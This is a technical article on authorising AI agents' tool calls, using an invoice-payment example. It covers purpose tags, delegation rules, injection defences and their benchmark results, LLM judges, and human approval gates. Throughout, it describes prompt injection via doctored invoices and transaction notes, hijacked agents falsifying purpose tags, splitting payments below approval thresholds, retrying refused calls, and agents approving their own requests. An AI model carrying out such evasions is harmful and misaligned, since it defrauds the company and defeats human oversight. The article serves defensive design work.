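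The intent check itself probably contributes little in the paper's own banking policy. The tool for sending money accepts two intents, `pay_bill` and `send_payment`, and both nearly repeat the tool's name. In one of the paper's two benchmarks, the software also showed the model the list of valid intents, so even a hijacked agent could pick an acceptable one. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that intent is "not a trusted assertion of benign behavior". AgentCap reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.4 to zero on both benchmarks, but all its checks were switched on together, so the result doesn't show how much the intent check contributed.

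According to Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, the declared intent does bind the token to a purpose, which prevents an agent from getting a token for one purpose and using it for another. However, their list of the gateway's checks includes the action and the resource but not the intent, so a gateway built from it would also need to compare the intent. The token's published fields also omit the call's arguments. The engine checks the account number before it issues the token, and AgentCap then relies on a trusted software wrapper around the tools to forward the same call. A company with a less trustworthy route between these two steps would want a hash of the arguments in the token.

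### Passing the purpose to a sub-agent

Agents often hand part of a task to other agents. The accounts-payable agent might ask a second agent to look up the supplier's account details. If the second agent could write its own tag, none of the restrictions on the first would carry over to it.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) states the necessary rule. An agent may create a grant for a sub-agent, the child, only if:

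$$\text{purpose}(G_{\text{child}}) \preceq \text{purpose}(G_{\text{parent}})$$

The symbol means that the child's purpose is the same as the parent's or falls under it. The data, operations and destinations in the child's grant must also be subsets of the parent's, and the child must be allowed fewer further handovers. In the paper's example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts passes the formatting to a sub-agent, and the purpose narrows from `contract.summarize` to `contract.summarize/format`. The sub-agent may transform and transmit text but not read the contracts, and it may send its output only to the user. If the parent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the grant before the sub-agent has proposed anything.

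The service receiving the request needs a way to verify all this. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each token contains the intent in words and a hash of the previous token, and the chain has to start with a human user. The hashes let the service trace a request back to that person. Checking that each purpose is narrower than the last is a separate step, because a chain can accurately record a purpose that was improperly widened.

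*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes two ways to narrow a sub-agent's permissions. An agent can ask a central server for a reduced token for the sub-agent, or it can use a token format that lets the holder add restrictions without contacting the server. The first suits a single organisation, and the second suits looser networks of agents. In both, the cryptography protects only the steps after the initial scope is set. Zhou and Zhang note that in some systems a language model selects that scope, and if the scope is too broad, every sub-agent may inherit the excess permissions.

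Under AgentCap's rule for sub-agents, a delegated token keeps the parent's action and resource, its budget and lifetime can't grow, and the permitted number of further handovers falls. The published rule doesn't mention the intent, so a company that relies on purposes would have to add that condition. *Mandato* (2026) includes another useful condition, which is that an action that needs a person's confirmation under the parent's authority can't become automatic under the child's. Without it, an agent could avoid Rule A, which requires the budget owner's approval above $10,000, by delegating the payment.

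### The purpose of the invoice payment

The company in the invoice example could use a small tree like this one:

```
finance
├── accounts payable
│   ├── settle invoice
│   │   ├── matched to an order
│   │   └── no matching order
│   └── maintain supplier records
├── payroll
└── financial reporting
```

The agent's registered purpose is "accounts payable". Suppose a clerk started the morning's run with the instruction "settle today's invoices", and the gateway derived "settle invoice" from it. For the $18,400 payment, the agent declares "matched to an order" and names the invoice, INV-7718. Each purpose falls under the one before it, so the decision point accepts the declaration as a candidate. It can then check the company's order records to see whether INV-7718 has a matching order. The gateway should fill in the registered and derived purposes itself and accept only the declared one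 from the agent.

Byun and Li attach intended purposes to data, but their test works equally well for a tool. The company allows `send_payment` for "settle invoice" and prohibits it for "no matching order":

$$AIP^{\downarrow} = \{\text{settle invoice, matched to an order, no matching order}\}$$

$$PIP^{\updownarrow} = \{\text{no matching order, settle invoice, accounts payable, finance}\}$$

$$IP^* = \{\text{matched to an order}\}$$

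The payment passes. It would fail with the tag "payroll" or "maintain supplier records", because the company never allowed those purposes for this tool. It would also fail with "settle invoice", because that purpose includes invoices without an order. The agent has to state the specific purpose, which is the one the decision point can check.

A payment can pass this test even if the company shouldn't make it. The supplier's bank details changed last week, and a payment to a fraudster's account for a genuine invoice would have the same tag. AgentCap's check on the origin of the account number would catch new details that appeared only in the invoice, but not if the fraudster had already persuaded someone to change the supplier record and the company treats that record as trusted. Rule C covers that case by blocking payments to recently changed details.

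The tag can also determine which other rules apply. The company might limit Rule B, same-day payment for critical suppliers, to invoices with a matching order, so that an unmatched invoice is never paid faster because it is urgent. It should not use tags to make exceptions to Rules A and C. If some purpose exempted a payment from approval, a hijacked agent could declare that purpose to avoid approval.

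### How finely to divide purposes

If the tree had stopped at "accounts payable", the test would have approved every payment the agent could propose. Finer categories allow tighter enforcement, and coarser ones increase the risk that legitimate and forbidden behaviour fall into the same category. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes this point about types of action, and it also applies to purposes.

In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, Bob accepts telemarketing calls on his home number but not on his business number. If the database records only that he agreed to "telemarketing", a query for that purpose returns both numbers. Agrawal and colleagues solve this by splitting the purpose into "telemarketing-home" and "telemarketing-business".

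Repeatedly splitting purposes soon makes the tree hard to manage. A payment for a matched invoice may go to a critical supplier or an ordinary one, may be above or below $10,000, and may use old or recently changed bank details. To capture these distinctions in the tree, the company would need eight purposes where it now has one, and each further yes-or-no distinction would double the number. Someone would have to maintain them all, and an agent would have more ways to pick the wrong one. Zhu and Wang's results suggest that requests would also be interpreted less reliably, since their models recognised broad classes of action far more reliably than exact limits.

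Most of these distinctions don't belong in the tree, because a rule can test them directly. The amount is an argument of the call, and the supplier's status and the date of the change are in the company's records. Kabir, Wang and Bertino (2011), in *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles*, supplemented allowed and prohibited purposes with conditional purposes, which permit a use of data only under stated conditions. Such conditions let a company keep the tree small. A new branch makes sense if some rule treats the two resulting purposes differently and someone other than the agent can tell them apart. "Matched to an order" meets both requirements. "Urgent payment" meets the second only if the company keeps its own record of what is urgent.

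A tree also allows each purpose only one parent. Byun and Li considered a structure that allows several, but chose the tree because it is efficient to store and process. This limit can be awkward in a large company. A customer refund belongs to both customer service and finance, and both departments may have rules about it. If the refund sits under customer service, a prohibition that finance places on its own branch won't apply to it, and the company has to write the prohibition a second time.

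## Whether a purpose tag can be trusted

The test in the purpose tree takes the tag as given, even though a hijacked model may have written it. Often the attacker does not need to change the tag. If hidden text in the invoice leads the agent to pay INV-7718 into a fraudster's account, the declaration "matched to an order" is still accurate. To tell this payment from a legitimate one, the decision point needs evidence other than the declaration, and someone has to define what would make a declared purpose true.

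### When an action is for a purpose

Agrawal and colleagues' database and Byun and Li's purpose tree both start from queries already labelled with a purpose. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) objected that such methods leave the labelling to intuition. They proposed that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible.

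In one example, a physician takes a patient's X-ray and sends the record to a private practice he owns for a special test. He is allowed to send the record for treatment but not for profit, and he tells the hospital's auditor that he sent it for treatment.

The auditor models the situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome, and a score for how well an action serves the purpose. In this model the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise the physician needs the outside test, which works 80% of the time. A diagnosis scores 12 and every other action scores 0. The value of following a plan σ from state s is:

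$$V(\sigma,s) = r(s,\sigma(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} t(s,\sigma(s))(s')\, V(\sigma,s')$$

Here r is the immediate score, t gives the probability of each next state s′, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that reduces the weight of later scores. If the X-ray already shows the problem, diagnosing at once is worth 12. Sending the record first delays the diagnosis by a step, which reduces its value to 12γ, or 10.8 if γ is 0.9. No best plan for treatment includes sending the record in that state, so a physician who did so broke the rule.

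The definition also excludes redundant actions, which could be dropped without the sequence serving the purpose any less. It does not require an action to be necessary. If either the outside test or an MRI scan would settle the diagnosis, whichever one the physician chooses is for diagnosis. An action can also be for a purpose and fail to achieve it.

The audit compares two sets of behaviour. The auditor can conclude that the logged actions were not for purpose p if:

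$$\log^{-1}(\ell) \cap \text{nbehv}(r^p) = \emptyset$$

The set on the left contains every behaviour that could have produced the log ℓ. The set on the right contains every behaviour that could result from a best plan for p with no redundant steps. If the sets overlap, the audit is inconclusive. Suppose the X-ray was unclear and the physician sent the record. Sending it fits the best plan for treatment, but also the best plan for profit, because each referral earns his practice money. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider it "practically impossible" to prove that someone acted only for a permitted purpose. It is easier to show compliance with a rule that forbids a purpose, since a log that fits no plan for profit shows that profit was not the purpose.

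They also surveyed how people use the word "purpose". The answers matched the planning definition much more closely than an older criterion, which was whether the action furthers the purpose.

### What the definition means for one tool call

On this account, nobody can establish the purpose of a `send_payment` call from the call alone. The purpose depends on what the agent has already done, what else it could have done and the state of the company's records. Tschantz and colleagues concentrate on audits after the event, when the whole sequence is available. A gateway has only the steps taken so far. It can refuse a call that contradicts its tag, but a call that fits its tag may still serve another purpose.

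They regard this gap as minor because someone whose behaviour fits the permitted purpose is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. For payments, this argument holds only if the model of the situation is detailed enough. If the model records that the agent paid the invoice but not which account received the money, a fraudulent payment looks identical to an honest one.

The definition also assumes an actor who plans well. An AI agent may open the same record twice because it planned badly, and a strict audit would count the second time as a violation. Mixed motives are another problem, because most people pursue several purposes at once and one plan can contain actions for different purposes (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*).

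A more practical version replaces the best plan with a workflow. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) defines a workflow as a collection of tasks with causal relationships between them, and treats completing it as achieving the purpose. The system then checks that the user may perform the action on the data for that purpose, and that the purpose can still be achieved. The workflow for the invoice might be to read it, match it to an order and pay it. A payment tagged "matched to an order" would fail the check if the agent had skipped the matching or if no order existed. AgentCap's list of required earlier steps is a simple check of this kind.

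### Where the arguments came from

The doctored invoice would pass a workflow check because the agent did read and match it. The account number is the sign of fraud, and AgentCap's check on protected arguments is meant to catch it. The policy's author marks the task instruction and certain fields of the company's own applications as trusted, and free text in documents as untrusted. AgentCap records the values from each source and accepts a value from an untrusted document if it also appears in a trusted source.

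In November 2026, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. Pairing these tasks with injected attacks gave 949 attacked instances.

| Model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Loss on tasks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |

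The losses amount to about three and seven of the 97 tasks. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, with 1,054 attacks, the attack success rate fell from 23.24% to 8.63% for GPT-4o and from 11.95% to 0% for GPT-5.4. The losses there were 11.7 points for GPT-4o and 5.9 points for GPT-5.4, measured on only 51 tasks.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao sort the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o into three groups. Some only made the agent write specific text, which involves no tool call. Others changed an argument that the policy did not protect. The rest put the attacker's value in a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The last two groups succeeded because of mistakes in the policy, and a company writing its own policies would probably make more of these mistakes.

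Each figure comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The policies also had an advantage because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote them by hand for each domain, using descriptions of the tools and the user tasks. They froze the policies before testing. An agent that receives requests nobody foresaw might lose more tasks than the tested agents did.

### Limits taken from the request

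Another approach uses no label and turns the user's request directly into limits on tools and their arguments. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes these limits as symbolic rules, and ordinary code applies them to every tool call.

The rules can change during the task. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading emails and posting messages. A solver, a program that uses logic to determine what a set of rules permits, compares the new rules with the old. The change takes effect immediately unless it permits something the old rules did not, in which case it needs approval.

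With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the approver accepted every expansion. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, the rate was 0%. Only 6% of the updates were expansions.

Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao got a worse result when they ran Progent themselves with GPT-4o. Agents completed 68.04% of tasks without an attack and 59.64% under attack, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% for AgentCap. They attribute the difference to generated rules that allowed only the argument values the model had anticipated. The comparison is uneven because Progent had to write its rules during each run, while AgentCap used policies prepared with knowledge of the tasks.

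Progent's model reads tool results when it proposes an update, so an attacker's text can influence the proposal. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, keep such text away from the model that writes the policy. That model sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation. Its policy describes permitted sequences of calls and can compare a later argument with an earlier result. For the request "pay invoice INV-7718", an invented policy in Sapien's language might be:

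```
read_invoice(invoice_id="INV-7718")@inv
  . get_supplier(supplier_id=PREDICATE(supplier_on_invoice))@sup
  . send_payment(invoice_id="INV-7718",
                 amount=PREDICATE(equals_invoice_total),
                 bank_account=PREDICATE(equals_account_on_file))
```

The dots set the order of the calls, and `@inv` and `@sup` store the calls' results. Each predicate is a small Python function, and the last one compares the proposed account with the supplier record. Arguments that the policy omits can take any value. This policy omits the currency, so a hijacked agent could pay 18,400 pounds instead of dollars.

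Some requests rely on a document, such as a to-do list, for their details. For these, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent fetches the document. If an attacker can edit the document, the new part of the policy will reflect the attacker's wishes.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien more severely than the other researchers tested their systems, because they assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely. They then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of the 949 AgentDojo attacks, depending on which of four Gemini and Claude models wrote them. Simple lists of permitted tools ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. The remaining 5% to 7% for Sapien's policies cannot be compared with AgentCap's zero, because in AgentCap's test GPT-5.4 resisted about two-thirds of the attacks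 even without a defence.

The results were weaker on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks for which Tiffany and colleagues chose attacks that use tools the task itself needs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, and the tool lists ruled out 32.4%. Agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks with a policy than without one. The added time was a bigger drawback, as an average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds without it.

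*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also derives the limits from the request and the tools' specifications. It assigns each argument a permitted source, which can be the request, a trusted record, the output of a named tool or the agent's own choice. Each permission covers a limited number of uses. If the agent needs a step that the limits don't cover, a separate model reviews the step and can add a narrow permission.

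With Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Attacks on AgentLAB develop over many steps, and the attacker spreads the instructions over several records until the harmful action looks like a necessary part of the job. ToolFence reduced their success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%. The 0% on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of how well ToolFence protects an agent that works for hours.

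A vague request produces a broad policy, as Tiffany and colleagues warn. In the invoice example, the clerk's instruction, "settle today's invoices", names no supplier, amount or account, so the limits would have to come from the company's records, as they do in the policy above.

### A model that judges each call

A company can also use a second language model to check whether each call fits the request. Google offers this as semantic governance policies, which were in preview on its Gemini platform in November 2026. According to Google Cloud, the second model receives the user's prompt, the chat history, the list of tools, the proposed calls and the company's rules in plain English. It checks every call against the user's intent and the rules, then returns allow or deny with a reason. The gateway removes denied calls before they reach the agent.

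Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of a finance agent at a company with one rule, that unreleased results must stay inside the company. The rule allows an email to the controller but blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document with hidden text that tells it to delete some drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

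The agent does not have to declare a purpose, so there is no tag to falsify. But if the chat history includes documents the agent has read, an attacker can write text in them aimed at the judge as well as the agent. The judge also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece, so a company that relies on the check has to turn streaming off. Google Cloud's overview doesn't report an attack success rate or how many tasks fail because of the check.

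Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, give the model a smaller job. For each call it receives the request, the tool's description, the arguments and earlier tool results, and it answers five questions from fixed lists of options:

- Does the user want an action or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data?
- Does the tool serve the user's goal?
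- Does the request justify the arguments?

A fixed, ordered list of rules turns the model's answers into a decision to allow or deny the call, and denies any combination of answers that no rule covers. In one example, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but a note from Eve in the transaction history tells the agent to send the money to her. The model's answers mark the payment tool as serving Alice's goal, but Eve's account as not justified by Alice's request. The rules deny the call, and the agent can try again with Bob's account.

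Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on 7,545 attacks drawn from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. MetaPermit reduced the attack success rate from 26.49% to 0% with Qwen3-235B and from 2.85% to 0.08% with MiniMax-M2.7. An audit found that the agent had not carried out any of the six attacks still counted as successful.

This substantially reduced task completion. Under attack, Qwen3-235B completed 50.13% of tasks instead of 62.37%, and MiniMax-M2.7 completed 53.92% instead of 62.77%. Most of the drop came from AgentDyn, where Qwen3-235B's completion rate on GitHub tasks fell from 69.11% to 19.22%, which would make the agent nearly useless for that work.

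### The contribution of the tag alone

All these attack success rates measure whole systems, and none of the tests compares the same system with and without a declared purpose. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran five smaller scenarios on AgentCap's separate mechanisms, including delegation, required steps and forbidden combinations of permissions. None isolates the intent check.

The most useful evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues removed parts of ToolFence one at a time and tested it with Llama3.3-70B on Agent Security Bench, a benchmark that includes false entries planted in an agent's memory. Attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time without any defence and 5.1% of the time with the full system. When ToolFence still restricted the tools, their effects and the number of uses but did not check argument values, 24.0% of attacks succeeded.

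A purpose tag mostly serves the same function as those remaining restrictions, since it determines which kinds of action fit the task. If so, a tag that was always correct might stop about half of these attacks, and checks on arguments would have to handle most of the rest. A tag written by a hijacked model would stop fewer.

MetaPermit offers similar evidence on a smaller scale. Ma and colleagues gave its model 95 malicious calls, along with text that revealed the rules and told the model how to answer. The rules denied all 95. The question of whether the tool serves the goal was enough to block 94, which suggests that a check on purpose can work well when the attacker wants something unrelated to the task. That question would not have stopped Eve, whose payment used the right tool. In another test, removing the question about arguments raised the number of successful attacks from one to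 two in 105 cases, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

None of the models in these experiments was among the strongest available in December 2026. Newer models may resist more attacks unaided and write better limits, but the declared purpose would still depend on the agent that writes it.

### Fixed rules and model judges

Two experiments compare fixed rules with a model that decides directly. Ma and colleagues compared MetaPermit's rules with a judge that used the same model and information but was asked simply to allow or deny. With Qwen3-235B, attack success was close to zero either way, but agents completed 29.25% of tasks under the rules and 12.75% under the judge. Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with a judge that reviewed every call. ToolFence let 5.1% of attacks through and made tasks take 1.8 times as long as with no defence, while the judge let 7.0% through and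 made them take 3.6 times as long. Both teams were testing their own designs, so someone else might build a better judge.

Judges' verdicts on the same call can also vary. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 calls 20 times each, with identical inputs. The direct judge gave the same verdict all 20 times for only 32% of the calls. MetaPermit did so for 42%. Its rules are fixed, but the model's answers to the five questions still vary. Help Net Security reported that Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, told customers that the verdicts of Google's judge "may vary" and recommended reviewing them in a trial mode before enforcing them.

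An agent can retry a refused call. If a judge wrongly allowed a certain payment one time in ten, and its errors were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts got through. A company that uses a judge should therefore store each refusal and apply it to any repeat of the same call.

Fixed rules cannot assess meaning. In Sapien's AgentDojo test, 82.1% of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, usually the content of a message or file that the agent was allowed to write. Sapien can ask a model a narrow question about such content, for example whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The model's answer can block a call that the fixed rules permit but can never permit one that they block. A company could divide the work in the same way. One of Google Cloud's sample rules has the judge refuse refunds over $75, but ordinary code can check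 the amount without error. The judge is more useful for deciding whether a letter to a supplier reveals confidential terms.

Neither method helps when the false information comes from a source the company trusts. Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorised proposals, and ToolFence's full set of limits allowed five. All five came from one task, in which the user's own request said the attacker's account belonged to a "new landlord", so the account number had the right origin and the payment fitted the request. A fraudulent change to a supplier's record has the same effect, so the company has to refer the $18,400 payment to a person who can telephone the supplier.

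## How an approval step is inserted into an agent's work

Before the $18,400 leaves the company, somebody has to find out whether the supplier really changed its bank details. The agent therefore has to stop between proposing the payment and making it, possibly for hours, and the payment that finally goes out has to be the one the person agreed to. An approval gate does this by turning a single tool call into a process with several states:

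```
proposed → held → sent to approver ─┬→ approved → executed once → recorded
                                    ├→ rejected → recorded
                                    └→ expired  → recorded
```

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software that agents operate, explains how to hold a tool call for approval. When a call needs approval, the system saves a snapshot with the tool's name, the parameters, the records they refer to and the risk assessment. It sends a request to the approver and gives the agent a reference number and an estimated wait. After approval, the system loads the snapshot and continues from it. The agent doesn't write the call again, which matters because a model could produce different arguments the second time. After a rejection, the agent receives the approver's reason and can pass it on to the user.

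The agent can do other work while it waits, so one held payment need not delay the rest of the day's invoices. Steps that depend on the payment still have to wait. If the agent marked INV-7718 as paid while the request was pending, the company's books would be wrong.

### What sends an action to a person

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The last column applies the tiers to the accounts-payable agent.

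| Tier | Kind of action | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | The action goes ahead | Look up an order |
| Notify | Medium risk | The action goes ahead and an operator learns of it | Mark an invoice as disputed |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | The action waits for a person | Send a large payment |

AWS recommends writing the tiers as policies that the gateway enforces, and filtering out forbidden actions automatically so that reviewers see only the unclear cases. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) likewise puts prohibitions first, followed by rules that allow low-risk actions, and leaves everything else to a person. An action that nobody anticipated therefore waits for a decision instead of going through. However, a new tool may generate many approval requests until someone writes rules for it.

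*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft specification, lists five sources of risk in an action: irreversibility, size, the agent's uncertainty, lack of precedent, and missing authority. A sixth category covers fixed rules that the other five don't explain. Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, adds security measures that could take a system offline and access to highly sensitive documents. A purpose tag can also trigger the approval step. For example, the company could send payments tagged "no matching order" to a person instead of refusing them.

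The gateway can check most of these against the call and the company's records, but it has to rely on the agent to report uncertainty, and a hijacked agent could report that it was certain. The agent's report should therefore be able to add an approval but never remove one. An agent could also avoid a threshold by splitting a payment. For example, two payments of $9,200 would each stay under Rule A's limit of $10,000, although they total $18,400. To prevent this, the decision point has to add up the payments for each invoice or supplier.

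### Who should approve

Who should approve depends on the decision. The user who gave the task can tell whether the agent understood it. In Vuppala's example in Biometric Update, an employee, Emily, asks for access to a dashboard. She confirms the request before the agent submits it, but a designated approver with authority over the dashboard decides whether she gets access. In the invoice run, the clerk who started it can confirm that the agent chose the right invoice, but under Rule A the budget owner must make the spending decision.

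A line manager may know whether the clerk should be running payments, but the budget owner is more likely to know whether the goods arrived. The system's owner is usually the best judge of a change to a database, because they understand what else depends on it. None of these people necessarily knows whether a supplier has a new bank account, so the staff who maintain supplier records have to check.

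A company may want two people to approve a large payment. Schrock's example is a $2.4 million wire transfer that needs two approvals, and Microsoft (2026) includes approval by several people in its open-source toolkit for governing agents. A second approval adds little if both people see the same incomplete information. Two policies may also name different approvers for the same action, so the company needs a rule for combining the policies when this happens.

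Separation of duties means that no single person or agent may complete every step of a sensitive process. Schrock's draft accordingly forbids the initiator of an action from approving it, but defines the initiator as the entity that proposes the action, typically the agent. A clerk who told the agent to pay an invoice could then approve the payment. To keep the duties separate, the company should also bar from approval whoever gave the instruction and, for the $18,400 payment, whoever entered the new bank details.

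The agent must also be unable to approve its own request, which is hard to ensure if it can click any button in the user's browser. For high-risk actions, Vuppala recommends a confirmation that the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login credential stored on the person's device) or a biometric check that detects a live person.

### Confirmation on a separate device

In March 2026, IBM, Auth0 (an identity company) and Yubico (a maker of security keys) presented a joint design for adding human approval to an agent's work. As IBM describes it, a policy engine checks each action the agent proposes and lets routine ones continue. If an action is risky, Auth0 contacts the approver through a separate channel with a message such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". The approver consents by touching a physical security key, which software can't do remotely.

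Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* sets out its part of the process:

1. The agent's backend, the software that runs it, sends a request with the approver's identifier and, optionally, structured details of the transaction.
2. Auth0 returns a request number.
3. The backend uses that number to ask repeatedly whether there is an answer.
4. Meanwhile Auth0 notifies the approver's phone, which shows the details and takes the answer.
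5. After an approval, Auth0 gives the backend an access token for the action.

Auth0 can also send the request by email, but it recommends the phone notification because email is more vulnerable to phishing.

The application chooses the approver when it sends the request, so a company that uses this process for payments has to take the approver's name from its budget records. If the agent could choose, it could ask whoever was most likely to agree. The structured details also matter because the required message can have at most 64 characters, too few to describe the payment and warn about the new account. The process is based on a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* leaves detailed checking of the approved transaction to the system that receives the token, so the payment system must compare the amount and account in the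 call with those the person approved.

Touching a security key shows that someone was present, but not necessarily what they agreed to. According to Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows*, Yubico's newer firmware lets the key sign individual actions, using a web standard still in preview. Because the key has no screen, the approver still relies on a phone or computer to display the right payment.

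### Absence and time limits

Approvers go on holiday and miss messages. AWS advises companies to set a time limit after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. The safe default for a payment is not to pay. The company should name deputies in advance and apply the same separation of duties to them, so that a request doesn't go to the clerk who started the run.

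Auth0's requests expire after five minutes at most. A budget owner in an hour-long meeting would miss several of them, so the company has to keep the payment in its own queue and send a new request later. AWS also recommends monitoring the queue's length.

An approval needs an expiry time of its own, because circumstances change after someone agrees. In Schrock's example, the approver's signature expires 15 minutes after the request. A shorter limit reduces the chance of acting on old information, but the company has to ask for approval again more often. Vuppala's design also checks, just before it grants access, that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard.

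### How much one approval covers

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026, many of them coding tools. Fifteen could pause for a person's approval in the following ways. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and systems the agent can reach.

| Design choice | Options in use | Examples |
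|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | One command or call; a change to a file; a whole plan; wider permissions | Claude Code asks about commands; Devin asks about the plan and later the finished code |
| When the agent stops | At every action; on leaving a sandbox; at a known danger; when its confidence is low | Codex stops at the edge of its sandbox |
| Possible answers | Yes or no; yes from now on; edit the action; add comments | LangChain lets the person edit the call |
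| Information shown | A bare question; the raw command; an explanation of the risk; a comparison of old and new text | ChatGPT Actions shows very little |
| Ways to ask less often | Remember earlier answers; allow everything in the sandbox; approve a session; turn approvals off | Copilot CLI can approve a whole session |

Wang and colleagues relied on public documentation, so they may have missed undocumented controls. Products have also changed since their survey. They found no product that compared an agent's calls with the user's request, but Google had such a check in preview by November.

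Approving one call at a time gives the person the most control and causes the most interruptions. According to Wang and colleagues, a single coding task can produce dozens of requests. Approving a plan replaces these with one decision, but the agent may not yet know the details of the later steps. If the budget owner approves "pay today's matched invoices" before the agent has read them, the gateway still needs limits on the amounts and accounts.

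*Agent Authenticator* (2026) combines approval of a class of actions with approval of individual actions. A person signs a mandate that states which actions an agent may take at a given service and when that permission expires. For certain listed actions, the system also sends a summary to the approver's device, and the approver's signature covers only that action. A company could let its agent look up suppliers under the mandate but require separate approval for every payment over $10,000.

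Approving a whole session, or choosing "always allow", is riskier than approving one action at a time because the permissions accumulate. Wang and colleagues found only two products that let anyone narrow them later. A person who checks one genuine invoice and then chooses "always allow" for `send_payment` also approves payment of any doctored invoice that follows.

If the budget owner edits a payment call on the approval screen, for example to correct the account number, the result is a new payment that nobody else has checked, and the budget owner is now its initiator. The gateway should check the edited call against the policies again and, where the company requires separation of duties, send it to a different approver.

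### Binding the approval to one action

European payment rules already apply a strict version of this principle to customers' online payments. The code that confirms a payment works only for the amount and payee the customer agreed to. For a batch of payments, *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, a question put to the European Banking Authority, notes that the code must be specific to the total and the named payees. A company approving an agent's batch should also fix the amount for each payee, because the total could otherwise be split differently among them.

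Like CAVA, Schrock's draft identifies an action by a hash, but this one covers every parameter, including the amount. The approver's own key signs the hash together with the exact version of the policy, a random number that prevents reuse and an expiry time. Just before execution, the gateway can apply a test of this kind:

$$H(a') = H(a) \;\land\; s' = s \;\land\; t < t_{\text{exp}} \;\land\; \text{unused}$$

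Here a is the approved action and a′ is the action about to run. H is the hash, s and s′ are the relevant facts at approval and at execution, t is the current time and t_exp is the expiry time. The relevant facts must include only those the decision depended on, such as the supplier's status. Otherwise, any change in the company's records would cancel the approval.

The hash helps only if the approver saw the action that was hashed. Schrock requires the approval screen to build its text from the action itself, because a separate description could be wrong. TYPO3's *ADR-132*, a design record from the documentation of a content-management system, describes a screen that sent back only the run's identifier and a yes or no, so a user could approve a step the screen had never displayed. The module's existing check also ran before the software claimed the step, so the step could change in between.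 The developers replaced this with a single definition of the hash, which both the display and the check use.

A tool call's parameters also have to exist when the person decides whether to approve it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's CUGA agent, which writes code that calls its tools. A policy system scans the code before it runs. If the code uses a tool on the approval list, CUGA pauses until a person agrees, or continues if the company has configured automatic approval. In a demonstration, CUGA pauses code that would delete a database. But code can compute an amount as it runs or repeat a call for every invoice in a list, so a person approving it may not know exactly what it will pay. A company using CUGA for payments would need another check when each call reaches the gateway.

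Shlomov and colleagues report that CUGA's policies raised task success on two benchmarks by 15 to 37.7 percentage points. This is weak evidence about approval, because the five policies they describe for the harder benchmark give the agent instructions or warnings about tools, and none requires a person's consent.

Even an unchanged call can become wrong between approval and execution. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid. If the company blocks the supplier before the update runs, the call's hash still matches, but the reason for approving it no longer holds. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties the approval to the current state and to one execution, so blocking the supplier invalidates the approval.

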